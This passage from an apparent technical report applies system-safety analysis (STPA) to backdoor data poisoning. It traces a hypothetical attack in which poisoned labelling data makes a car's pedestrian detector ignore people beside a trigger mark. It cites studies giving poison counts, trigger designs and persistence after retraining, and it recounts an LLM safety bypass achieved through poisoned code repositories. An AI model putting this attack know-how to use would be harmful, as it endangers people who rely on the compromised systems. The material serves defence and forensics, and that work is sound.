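The small number of altered images is another weak point. The invented attacker alters 0.05 percent of the dataset, but the attack that changed the training program used a poisoning rate of 50 percent. In the closest experiment on roads, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10 percent of the training data of a model that finds lane markings. They then placed traffic cones as triggers on closed roads, by day and by night. In tests on 100 images, the attack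 shifted the detected lanes sideways 57 percent of the time. Their attacker could change the training data and knew which model the victim would use, but did not control its training.

Smaller shares of poisoned data have worked on robots. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was on the table, the arm failed its assigned task in 72 of 80 trials, and in 46 of the 80 it carried out the attacker's task instead. The arm also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the 46 redirected trials are stronger evidence that the attack worked. This attacker also controlled the training. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a 50 percent success rate for its own attack in another test on a real robot arm.

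300 examples would be plenty if the detector responded to poisoning like the language models that Souly and colleagues tested. In their fine-tuning experiments, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent at all three dataset sizes tested. But the number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. 20 examples were enough at the highest rate tested, while the attack needed 90 at the lowest. The carmaker's developers choose the learning rate, and a pedestrian detector may behave differently from a language model.

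The mark also has to work from whatever distance and angle a car approaches. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a detector with a small mark in one corner of the image. When they moved the mark around the whole image, the backdoor worked only about 4 percent of the time on average, so they trained with photographs of a mug from several angles, in many sizes and places. The invented attacker would have to vary the 300 marks in the same way. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) discusses putting a trigger on the rear of a vehicle parked by the roadside, where a passing car's camera would capture it, but only as a possibility and not as a road test.

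*BadDreamer* (2026) also provides some evidence for the last part of the scenario, in which the software wrongly registers a clear road. It describes a backdoor in a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. After the trigger appears, the model leaves a rider out of the predicted frames, and planning software could then treat the road as clear.

None of these experiments combines an attacker who can change only the data, a share as small as 0.05 percent, and a mark beside a pedestrian on a real road, so the scenario is possible but unproven. The analyst should keep it and add a second scenario in which the attacker changes the training program, because the evidence for that attack is stronger. The second scenario needs its own handoff constraint.

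### The chain in one table

The table below combines the STPA entries with the companies' records. Model 4.2 is the poisoned vision model, and D-12 is its training dataset.

| Identifier | Phase | Date | Item | Evidence held | Next link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Labelling | 3 March | Account 52 alters 300 images in batch 9 | Edit log of the labelling platform | C-2 |
| C-2 | Labelling | 3 March | The labelling manager does not suspend the account (UCA-1) | Weekly login report | C-3 |
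| C-3 | Data approval | 20 March | The data team approves D-12, which includes batch 9 (UCA-2) | Signed list of file hashes; result of the sample check | C-4 |
| C-4 | Training | 18 April | Developers finish training model 4.2 on D-12 | Training record with the hashes of D-12 and the model | C-5 |
| C-5 | Release | 2 May | The release manager approves model 4.2 (UCA-3) | Test report; signed approval | C-6, through HC-1 |
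| C-6 | Operation | 15 June | The fleet team installs model 4.2 in 40,000 cars | Installation log with the file hash for each car | C-8 |
| C-7 | Operation | 9 September | A car's camera captures the mark beside a pedestrian | Images saved by the car | C-8 |
| C-8 | Operation | 9 September | The braking software gives no brake command (UCA-4) | Log of the software's inputs and commands | H-1, then L-1 |

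C-6 and C-7 both lead to C-8 because the crash needed both the installed model and the mark on the van.

### Backward from the failed brake to the account

The investigator starts with C-8. The software's log contains no brake command, which rules out a fault between the software and the brakes. The log does contain a radar reading of an object ahead, but no pedestrian detection from the vision model. The investigator now knows that the software sent no command because feedback was missing.

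To find out why the model missed the pedestrian, the investigator runs the car's saved image through the same model, which again reports only the van. Brightening the image makes no difference, but when the investigator paints over the yellow disc, the model reports the pedestrian. This test takes minutes and identifies the trigger (C-7), but only if the car saved the image. A car that saves images only when the model reports a pedestrian would have saved nothing, so the carmaker should also require a recording of the last seconds before any collision.

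The hash of the model file in the damaged car matches the installation log (C-6), the signed approval (C-5) and the training record (C-4). The training record leads to dataset D-12 (C-3). The investigator searches its 600,000 images for yellow discs and finds 300, all in batch 9. In each one, the pedestrian beside the disc has no box. The platform's edit log shows that account 52 made the last change to each image on the night of 3 March (C-1). Researchers call this kind of work poisoning forensics, a term in the title of *UTrace* (2024).

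The search is this easy only because the attacker used a mark that is rare on real roads. If the trigger had been a yellow umbrella, the search would also have returned many images that the attacker hadn't tampered with. The investigator would then have had to look for images with a missing box beside the umbrella and check whether one account had changed an unusual number of those images.

The trace leads to an account but doesn't identify a person. To find out whether the owner or a thief used the account, the investigator needs the detailed login records for 3 March. If the labelling company keeps them for six months, it deleted them on 3 September, six days before the crash. The weekly report (C-2) still exists, but it contains only login totals.

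At each link, the investigator also asks why the controller acted as it did. The person who did the sample check, for example, followed the data team's procedure exactly, so disciplining them would leave the procedure as weak as before. To confirm the cause, the developers still have to retrain the model with and without batch 9.

### Forward from the batch to other models

SC-2 requires the carmaker to protect its other cars, so the investigator now works from batch 9 towards everything that depends on it.

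| Model | Connection with batch 9 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Braking model 4.2, in 40,000 cars | Developers trained it on D-12 | Restore model 4.1, which developers trained before March |
| Braking model 4.3, awaiting approval | Developers continued training model 4.2 on new images | Refuse approval |
| Parking model | Developers used the images in batch 9 with the same boxes | Withdraw it until a test with the mark is complete |
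| Braking model for vans | A supplier adapted model 4.2 using its own images | Warn the supplier and stop installation |
| Labelling assistant, which suggests boxes for new images | Developers trained it on D-12 | Stop using it and recheck the images it has labelled |

A search for batch 9 in the lists of training data would find model 4.2, the parking model and the labelling assistant. It would miss the van model, because the supplier never received batch 9, only the model's parameters, which may contain the backdoor. It would also miss any later model trained on boxes that the labelling assistant suggested. The investigator therefore has to trace parameters and machine-made labels as well as images.

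The van model belongs in the table because a backdoor can pass, in weakened form, to a model retrained for a different task, as the experiment by Gu and colleagues shows. They took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new detector was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6 percent accurate when the sticker was present. In a Swedish detector retrained from a clean US model, the sticker reduced accuracy only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent.

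The same caution applies to model 4.3, since further training on clean images often leaves much of a backdoor in place. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74 to 64 percent. Dunnett and colleagues used 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the attack still hid more than 40 percent of marked signs. In a simulated robot, Huang and colleagues reduced the success rate from 86 to 73 percent. Training model 4.3 again from a version older than 3 March, without batch 9, would be safer.

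The forward trace also shows which cars the carmaker can leave alone. Cars without the June update still run model 4.1, so this batch doesn't affect them.

### One safeguard for each link

Some safeguards work only if somebody notices the attack. Others remove the danger even if everyone believes that the data are sound.

| Link | Safeguard | If nobody ever detects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Labellers need a second login step | Stops a thief who has only the password, but not the account's owner |
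| C-2 | The platform warns the manager when an account changes images outside its owner's working hours | Fails |
| C-3 | The data team attaches the returned boxes to its own copies of the images | Works against marks that somebody has pasted in |
| C-4 | Two companies label every image, and developers keep each box that either company drew | Works unless both companies omit the same pedestrians |
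| C-5 | The release manager requires a scan for backdoors | Fails |
| C-6 | The fleet team installs the model in 1,000 cars for the first month | Fails once the other cars receive the model |
| C-7 | The car slightly blurs each camera image before the model processes it | Helps a little |
| C-8 | The radar can cause the car to brake even when the model reports nothing | Works if the radar can detect the pedestrian |

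The safeguard for C-3 is cheap and would have stopped this attack even if nobody had noticed it. The labelling company returns only the positions of the boxes, and the data team blurs the faces itself, so the 300 pasted marks never reach the training set. The 300 boxes are still missing, but without the mark they have nothing in common that the model could learn as a trigger. The safeguard would not help against an attacker who uses something already in the pictures as the trigger, such as the yellow umbrella.

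Labelling everything twice (C-4) does help in that case, because the second company restores the deleted boxes. But it roughly doubles the cost of labelling and keeps every box that either company drew by mistake. The carmaker could limit the cost by double-labelling only images taken near crossings.

A backdoor scan is worth running, but a pass is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the limits of two earlier methods. One fails unless the attack makes the detector mistake one particular class of object for another. The other works only for detectors that process an image in two stages, and it assumes the backdoor is in a single part of the model. A trial in 1,000 cars would be no more reassuring, since the whole fleet drove for 86 days before the first failure.

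Blurring is the weakest of the measures that don't depend on detection. When Huang and colleagues blurred the images in their simulated robot, the attack's success rate fell from 86 to 73 percent, but the robot's success at ordinary tasks also fell, from 95 to 91 percent.

The radar is the last safeguard before the hazard, and it also protects against failures caused by dirty lenses and accidental labelling mistakes. If the carmaker instead used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and trained a second model to interpret the readings, that model could have a backdoor too. *MOBA* (2025) describes a physical trigger that makes other vehicles' lidar models fail to detect the vehicle carrying it, and reports high success rates on data collected outdoors. In *Mirage* (2026), the attacker poisons lidar data but leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the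 attack. A simple rule that brakes for any solid object in the car's path can't be poisoned this way because it isn't learned from data.

Such a rule creates a new unsafe control action for the analyst to add to the list: the braking software gives the brake command when the road is clear. If the radar mistakes a metal sign for a pedestrian on a motorway, the vehicle behind could hit the car. The designers could restrict radar-only braking to speeds typical of towns, where pedestrians are more common and a collision from behind is less severe. The rule would still apply at the crossing where the attacker put up the mark.

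## How well does the method work, what does it cost and what are the alternatives?

The braking example shows that an analyst can trace a missing brake command back to a labelling account. The analysis started from a known attack, so it doesn't show that the method would find an unknown one. Two published studies come closer to testing the method. One compares DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA, and in the other, a team of attackers tried to defeat a team that had planned its defences with STPA-Sec.

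### DeepSTPA compared with ordinary STPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* compares its DeepSTPA analysis of an automatic emergency brake with an ordinary STPA that other researchers published in 2021. It rates the two on six attributes:

| Attribute | Ordinary STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
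| Kinds of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Phase of the lifecycle | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Difficulty | Low | High |

DeepSTPA's developers gave these qualitative ratings themselves. The table doesn't show how many hazards each method found or how long each analysis took, so "high" cost could mean two extra days or two extra months.

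The wider coverage is weak evidence because it follows almost automatically from the larger diagram. A diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe control actions (UCAs), and the paper itself calls the result "non-surprising". Adding the test track's cleaning staff to the diagram would also lengthen the list of UCAs. A longer list is better only if the new entries include real routes to a loss that the team would otherwise have overlooked. The rows for kinds of cause and lifecycle phase restate what DeepSTPA adds to the diagram.

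The two analyses also cover different systems. The older one models a minimal brake with sensors, a controller and actuators, while DeepSTPA models a brake that uses reinforcement learning. Some of the extra causes, such as a badly designed reward function, exist only in the second system.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that if the diagram contains no developer, nothing prompts the analyst to ask when a developer's decision would be unsafe. A good analyst might still reach the reward function by asking why the model sent the wrong signal. To measure the difference, researchers could hide several flaws in one development process, give two teams equal time to analyze it, and count the flaws and false leads each team reports.

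### The drone-swarm exercise

Walsh and colleagues came closer to such a test in a March 2026 exercise. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks on a drone swarm and choose protections. The attackers knew little about the system, so they started from the tasks any surveillance drone has to do, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. They then used a modified STPA-Sec to look for ways to make each task go wrong.

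The attackers proposed 21 attacks, and all but one were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks (52 percent). Three attacks succeeded, seven succeeded partly and 11 failed, so 48 percent succeeded at least partly.

No team worked without STPA-Sec, so these figures can't show how it compares with other methods. Some outcomes also remain uncertain. For example, the outcome recorded for patterned patches meant to hide people from the vision model is that the attack needs to be tested in practice. The totals also don't show whether anticipating an attack helped to stop it, although two examples suggest that preparation mattered. The defenders used tags that identify friendly troops to stop intruders in disguise. They had nothing to stop ambiguous signals from luring a drone away, and that attack succeeded.

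Judging by their titles, none of the 20 attacks named on the slides acts during development. They include jamming the radio, blocking GPS, draining a battery, deceiving a distance sensor with mirrors, stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick and flooding the operator with alerts.

The defenders considered one change to development, adversarial training, which here means training the vision model on deceptive images to make patches less effective. They treated training as a place to add protection, but none of the named attacks targets training.

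The 52 and 48 percent therefore describe attacks on a patrol and don't measure how many attacks on the training data the defenders would have anticipated. To test whether a diagram limited to operation makes analysts overlook such attacks, Walsh and colleagues could repeat the exercise with new teams whose diagrams include development, and compare the attacks each pair of teams lists.

### The cost of linking

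Suppose an analysis contains 40 UCAs in development and 60 in operation. Any of the 40 could in principle contribute to any of the 60, so there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs.

If every link passes through one of five handoff constraints, the analyst asks two smaller sets of questions. Which constraints could each development action violate? That takes at most 40 × 5 = 200 links. Which operational actions could each violated constraint cause? That takes at most 5 × 60 = 300 more, or 500 in all. If each check takes five minutes, an invented figure, the work compares as follows:

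| | Direct pairs | Through five handoff constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Links to check | 2,400 | 500 |
| Time | 200 hours | 42 hours |
| Extra checks for one new development UCA | 60 | 5 |

Each added constraint reduces the saving, because it brings up to 100 more links to check. With 24 constraints, the analyst could have as many links to check as with direct pairs.

With this saving, the analysis also loses detail about which development action leads to which failure. Suppose one constraint requires all labels in the training data to be correct. The data team could violate it by approving false labels on pedestrians or on lane markings, and the violation could lead to a missing brake command or a wrong steering command. The links then connect both labeling errors to both failures, giving four routes, although probably only two are real: from pedestrians to braking and from lane markings to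 steering. An investigator who followed the links after a steering failure would waste time on the pedestrian labels.

Splitting the constraint in two removes the false routes but adds up to 100 links. HC-1, the constraint in the braking example, does not have this problem because it covers only pedestrians.

Handoff constraints handle combinations of development actions better than direct pairs do. The attack in the braking example needed both pasted marks and deleted boxes. To find such cases by brute force, the analyst would have to check 780 × 60 = 46,800 combinations of two development actions and one operational action. HC-1 sets conditions for the finished dataset, so it applies however many actions damaged the data.

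A reasonable compromise is to use the constraints for everything and add direct links only for the most dangerous operational actions. Checking the missing brake command against all 40 development actions adds 40 checks. Doing this for five such commands brings the total to 700 checks, less than a third of 2,400.

Retraining increases these numbers because operational actions can then affect development, with up to 2,400 pairs in that direction too. For example, the fleet team could return unverified images, so the analyst needs constraints on the data that come back from the cars.

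### Attack trees joined to fault trees

Engineers who want a probability rather than a list of scenarios often use trees. A fault tree links an accident to its possible causes through AND and OR gates, and an attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. Kumar and Stoelinga combined the two in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner et al., 2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. In the fault tree, a damaged rotor or a loss of control can cause the crash, and lost messages can cause the loss of control. The event "messages get lost" connects the fault tree to an attack tree, in which an attacker identifies the components that receive messages and floods them with traffic. Safety and security experts can each draw the tree they understand, which Pekaric and colleagues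 consider much easier than drawing the combined tree by hand.

An analyst can use such a tree to answer questions that STPA leaves open, such as which disruption is most likely within a given time or budget. *Time-dependent analysis of attacks* describes how to give each attack step a probability distribution for its duration and combine these into a result for the whole tree. An analyst could therefore include a six-month delay.

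The usual assumptions don't suit the car, however. Pekaric and colleagues use an exponential distribution, which makes an event that hasn't happened yet equally likely on every following day, but the carmaker installs its model on a planned date. Their tool also relies on public databases of known software vulnerabilities, which would not list false labels in one company's dataset.

The gates also handle dormant faults poorly. Some fault trees include a gate that responds only when events happen in a set order. Suppose this gate requires the carmaker to install the poisoned model before the mark appears. If the attacker puts the mark up in May and the carmaker installs the model in June, the gate doesn't respond, although cars are now in danger. A plain AND gate that treats past events as permanent can give a false alarm, because it responds even if somebody removed the mark before the model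 reached the road. The danger depends on which conditions hold at the same moment. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that attack-fault trees cannot model a system's state, but a state machine can.

Feedback is even harder to represent, because a fault tree generally contains no loops. To include retraining, the analyst would have to copy part of the tree for every model version. Pekaric and colleagues handle the loop outside the tree. Their tool can generate a new tree when the drone's software changes its own configuration, and the new risk values then influence the next change. A carmaker could likewise generate a new tree for each model release.

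Trees are therefore most useful after STPA has found a scenario, for deciding which step to make harder for the attacker.

### Data-flow STPA-Sec

Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, argue that STPA-Sec overlooks information that plays no part in a control loop. When a car receives a software update, STPA-Sec leads analysts to ask whether the car might accept an illegal request or drop a valid one, but doesn't directly prompt them to ask whether somebody is secretly reading the data. Yu et al. keep STPA's general steps but add a diagram of how data move through the system. They analyzed a digital car key with both methods and concluded that theirs identifies information problems more directly. As with DeepSTPA, the people who proposed the method also made the comparison.

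A data-flow diagram suits poisoning because it shows how a dataset moves. In the car case, it would show the altered images going from the labelling platform to the training program, and the cars' recorded images going back into the next training set. This return path is one kind of feedback that attack-fault trees handle badly. The diagram would also include the dataset itself, which has no place in a table of control actions.

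But an arrow marked "dataset" doesn't show that the data team could have refused the batch, or why the team believed the labels were sound. The arrow also has no date or version number unless the analyst adds them. Yu et al. recommend their method for use with other forms of STPA. For the car, the analyst could draw the data flow first and then ask who controls the flow at each arrow.

### Causality models and lifecycle threat models

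Researchers connected with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have started from methods for protecting company networks. In *Attacks on ML Systems*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that risk analysis designed for such networks no longer suits machine learning, and presented their own framework as an initial step.

*Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Singhal, 2025) proposes a new way to model cause and effect in these attacks. NIST's summary gives data poisoning as an example of what existing causality methods handle poorly, but it doesn't mention delays or retraining. To be useful for the car, a causality model would have to show that a cause in March can stay inactive until September, and that an effect in one model version can become a cause in the next.

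Lifecycle threat models divide development and use into stages and list the possible attacks at each. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks, consequences and countermeasures by stage for readers who know little about machine learning.

Batzolis and colleagues go into much more detail, with 32 stages for large language models. They start a new stage at each relevant change in who could attack, what they could reach or how they would get access. For example, they separate training on model answers from training on human preferences, because a different group of people could poison each.

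Their model represents time as a sequence of stages, without durations. It includes a feedback loop from the application back to the data, but the loop has no stage of its own, so its analysis is spread over three other parts of the model. An analyst who studies those parts separately could miss what happens when an attack passes through the loop twice.

With supporting operations and governance included, the model has 53 places at which to ask security questions. Batzolis and colleagues call this complexity its most fundamental limitation and suggest starting with just four layers and three handoffs. They apply the model to three kinds of attack but describe these as illustrations rather than validation.

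A lifecycle model shows where an attacker could get in, but not how a poisoned label would affect a car. It is a good checklist for the development diagram. If the lifecycle includes compressing the finished model and no controller in the diagram does this, the analyst has probably left one out.

### Has a poisoned training pipeline caused a documented loss?

A search of incident databases, news reports and research papers up to December 2026 found no case in which someone deliberately corrupted training data or the training process, the resulting model went into use and caused a loss there, and an investigator traced the loss back to the corruption. Several cases meet some of these conditions.

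The closest example involves DeepSeek R1, a language model from China. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the model was trained on, which let users get around its safety rules. The corruption therefore reached a released model, but the paper doesn't describe any resulting injury or theft. Its example of a major loss, in which a poisoned coding agent spreads security flaws for months before anyone notices, is an invented scenario set in 2028.

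In another case, the reported damage stayed within development. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) describes as unusually large for such a case. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused the intern of tampering with code in an internal model training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance said the tampering had not affected its official projects or other business.

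Some AI systems did cause harm in use, but it isn't clear that the harm came through training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) describes how members of a Reddit group planted fake news that the US president and vice president had died of rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then repeated. The OECD's incident monitor attributes this to "poisoned training or input data", which doesn't settle whether the attack happened during development or in operation. If the feature found the posts while answering a question, the attack happened in operation and didn't require corrupting a model.

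In an older example from 2016, coordinated users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive posts within 24 hours of its launch. Outpost24's *What is AI Data Poisoning?* distinguishes this from conventional poisoning because Tay learned from live conversations rather than a fixed dataset.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also records a real case of corrupted data. Somebody used a program to turn one ransomware file into many variants, which ended up in VirusTotal, a shared collection of suspicious files. Some variants couldn't even run, yet they were still labelled as the same family of ransomware. A malware detector trained on these files could have learned from useless examples, but no resulting loss is known.

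The number of entries in a database is weak evidence of how often poisoning causes losses. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a collection that includes both real attacks and realistic exercises. Liaghati's 2025 presentation on real attacks, *MITRE ATLAS*, includes some on the computing systems that host AI rather than on the model. To support its warning that the threat is no longer theoretical, Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites malware in a popular model repository and an experiment on medical misinformation. The malware was a real danger, but hiding harmful software beside a model is different from changing what the model learns. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* relies on eight constructed scenarios.

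One explanation for the missing case is that such attacks are rare or usually fail. Souly and colleagues note that even their experiments did not show a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that developers normally give a language model before release.

The other explanation is that poisoning has caused losses that nobody traced, because they looked like ordinary errors or the logs were gone. According to the health care study, privacy rules can also help attackers avoid detection. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months even though it was in ordinary software, where investigators have code to inspect.

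Without knowing how often losses occur, a carmaker can't calculate how many crashes 42 hours of linking would prevent. It can still start with the safeguards that also prevent ordinary accidents, such as double labelling and a radar that can brake on its own. The value of a backdoor scan depends much more on how common backdoor attacks are.
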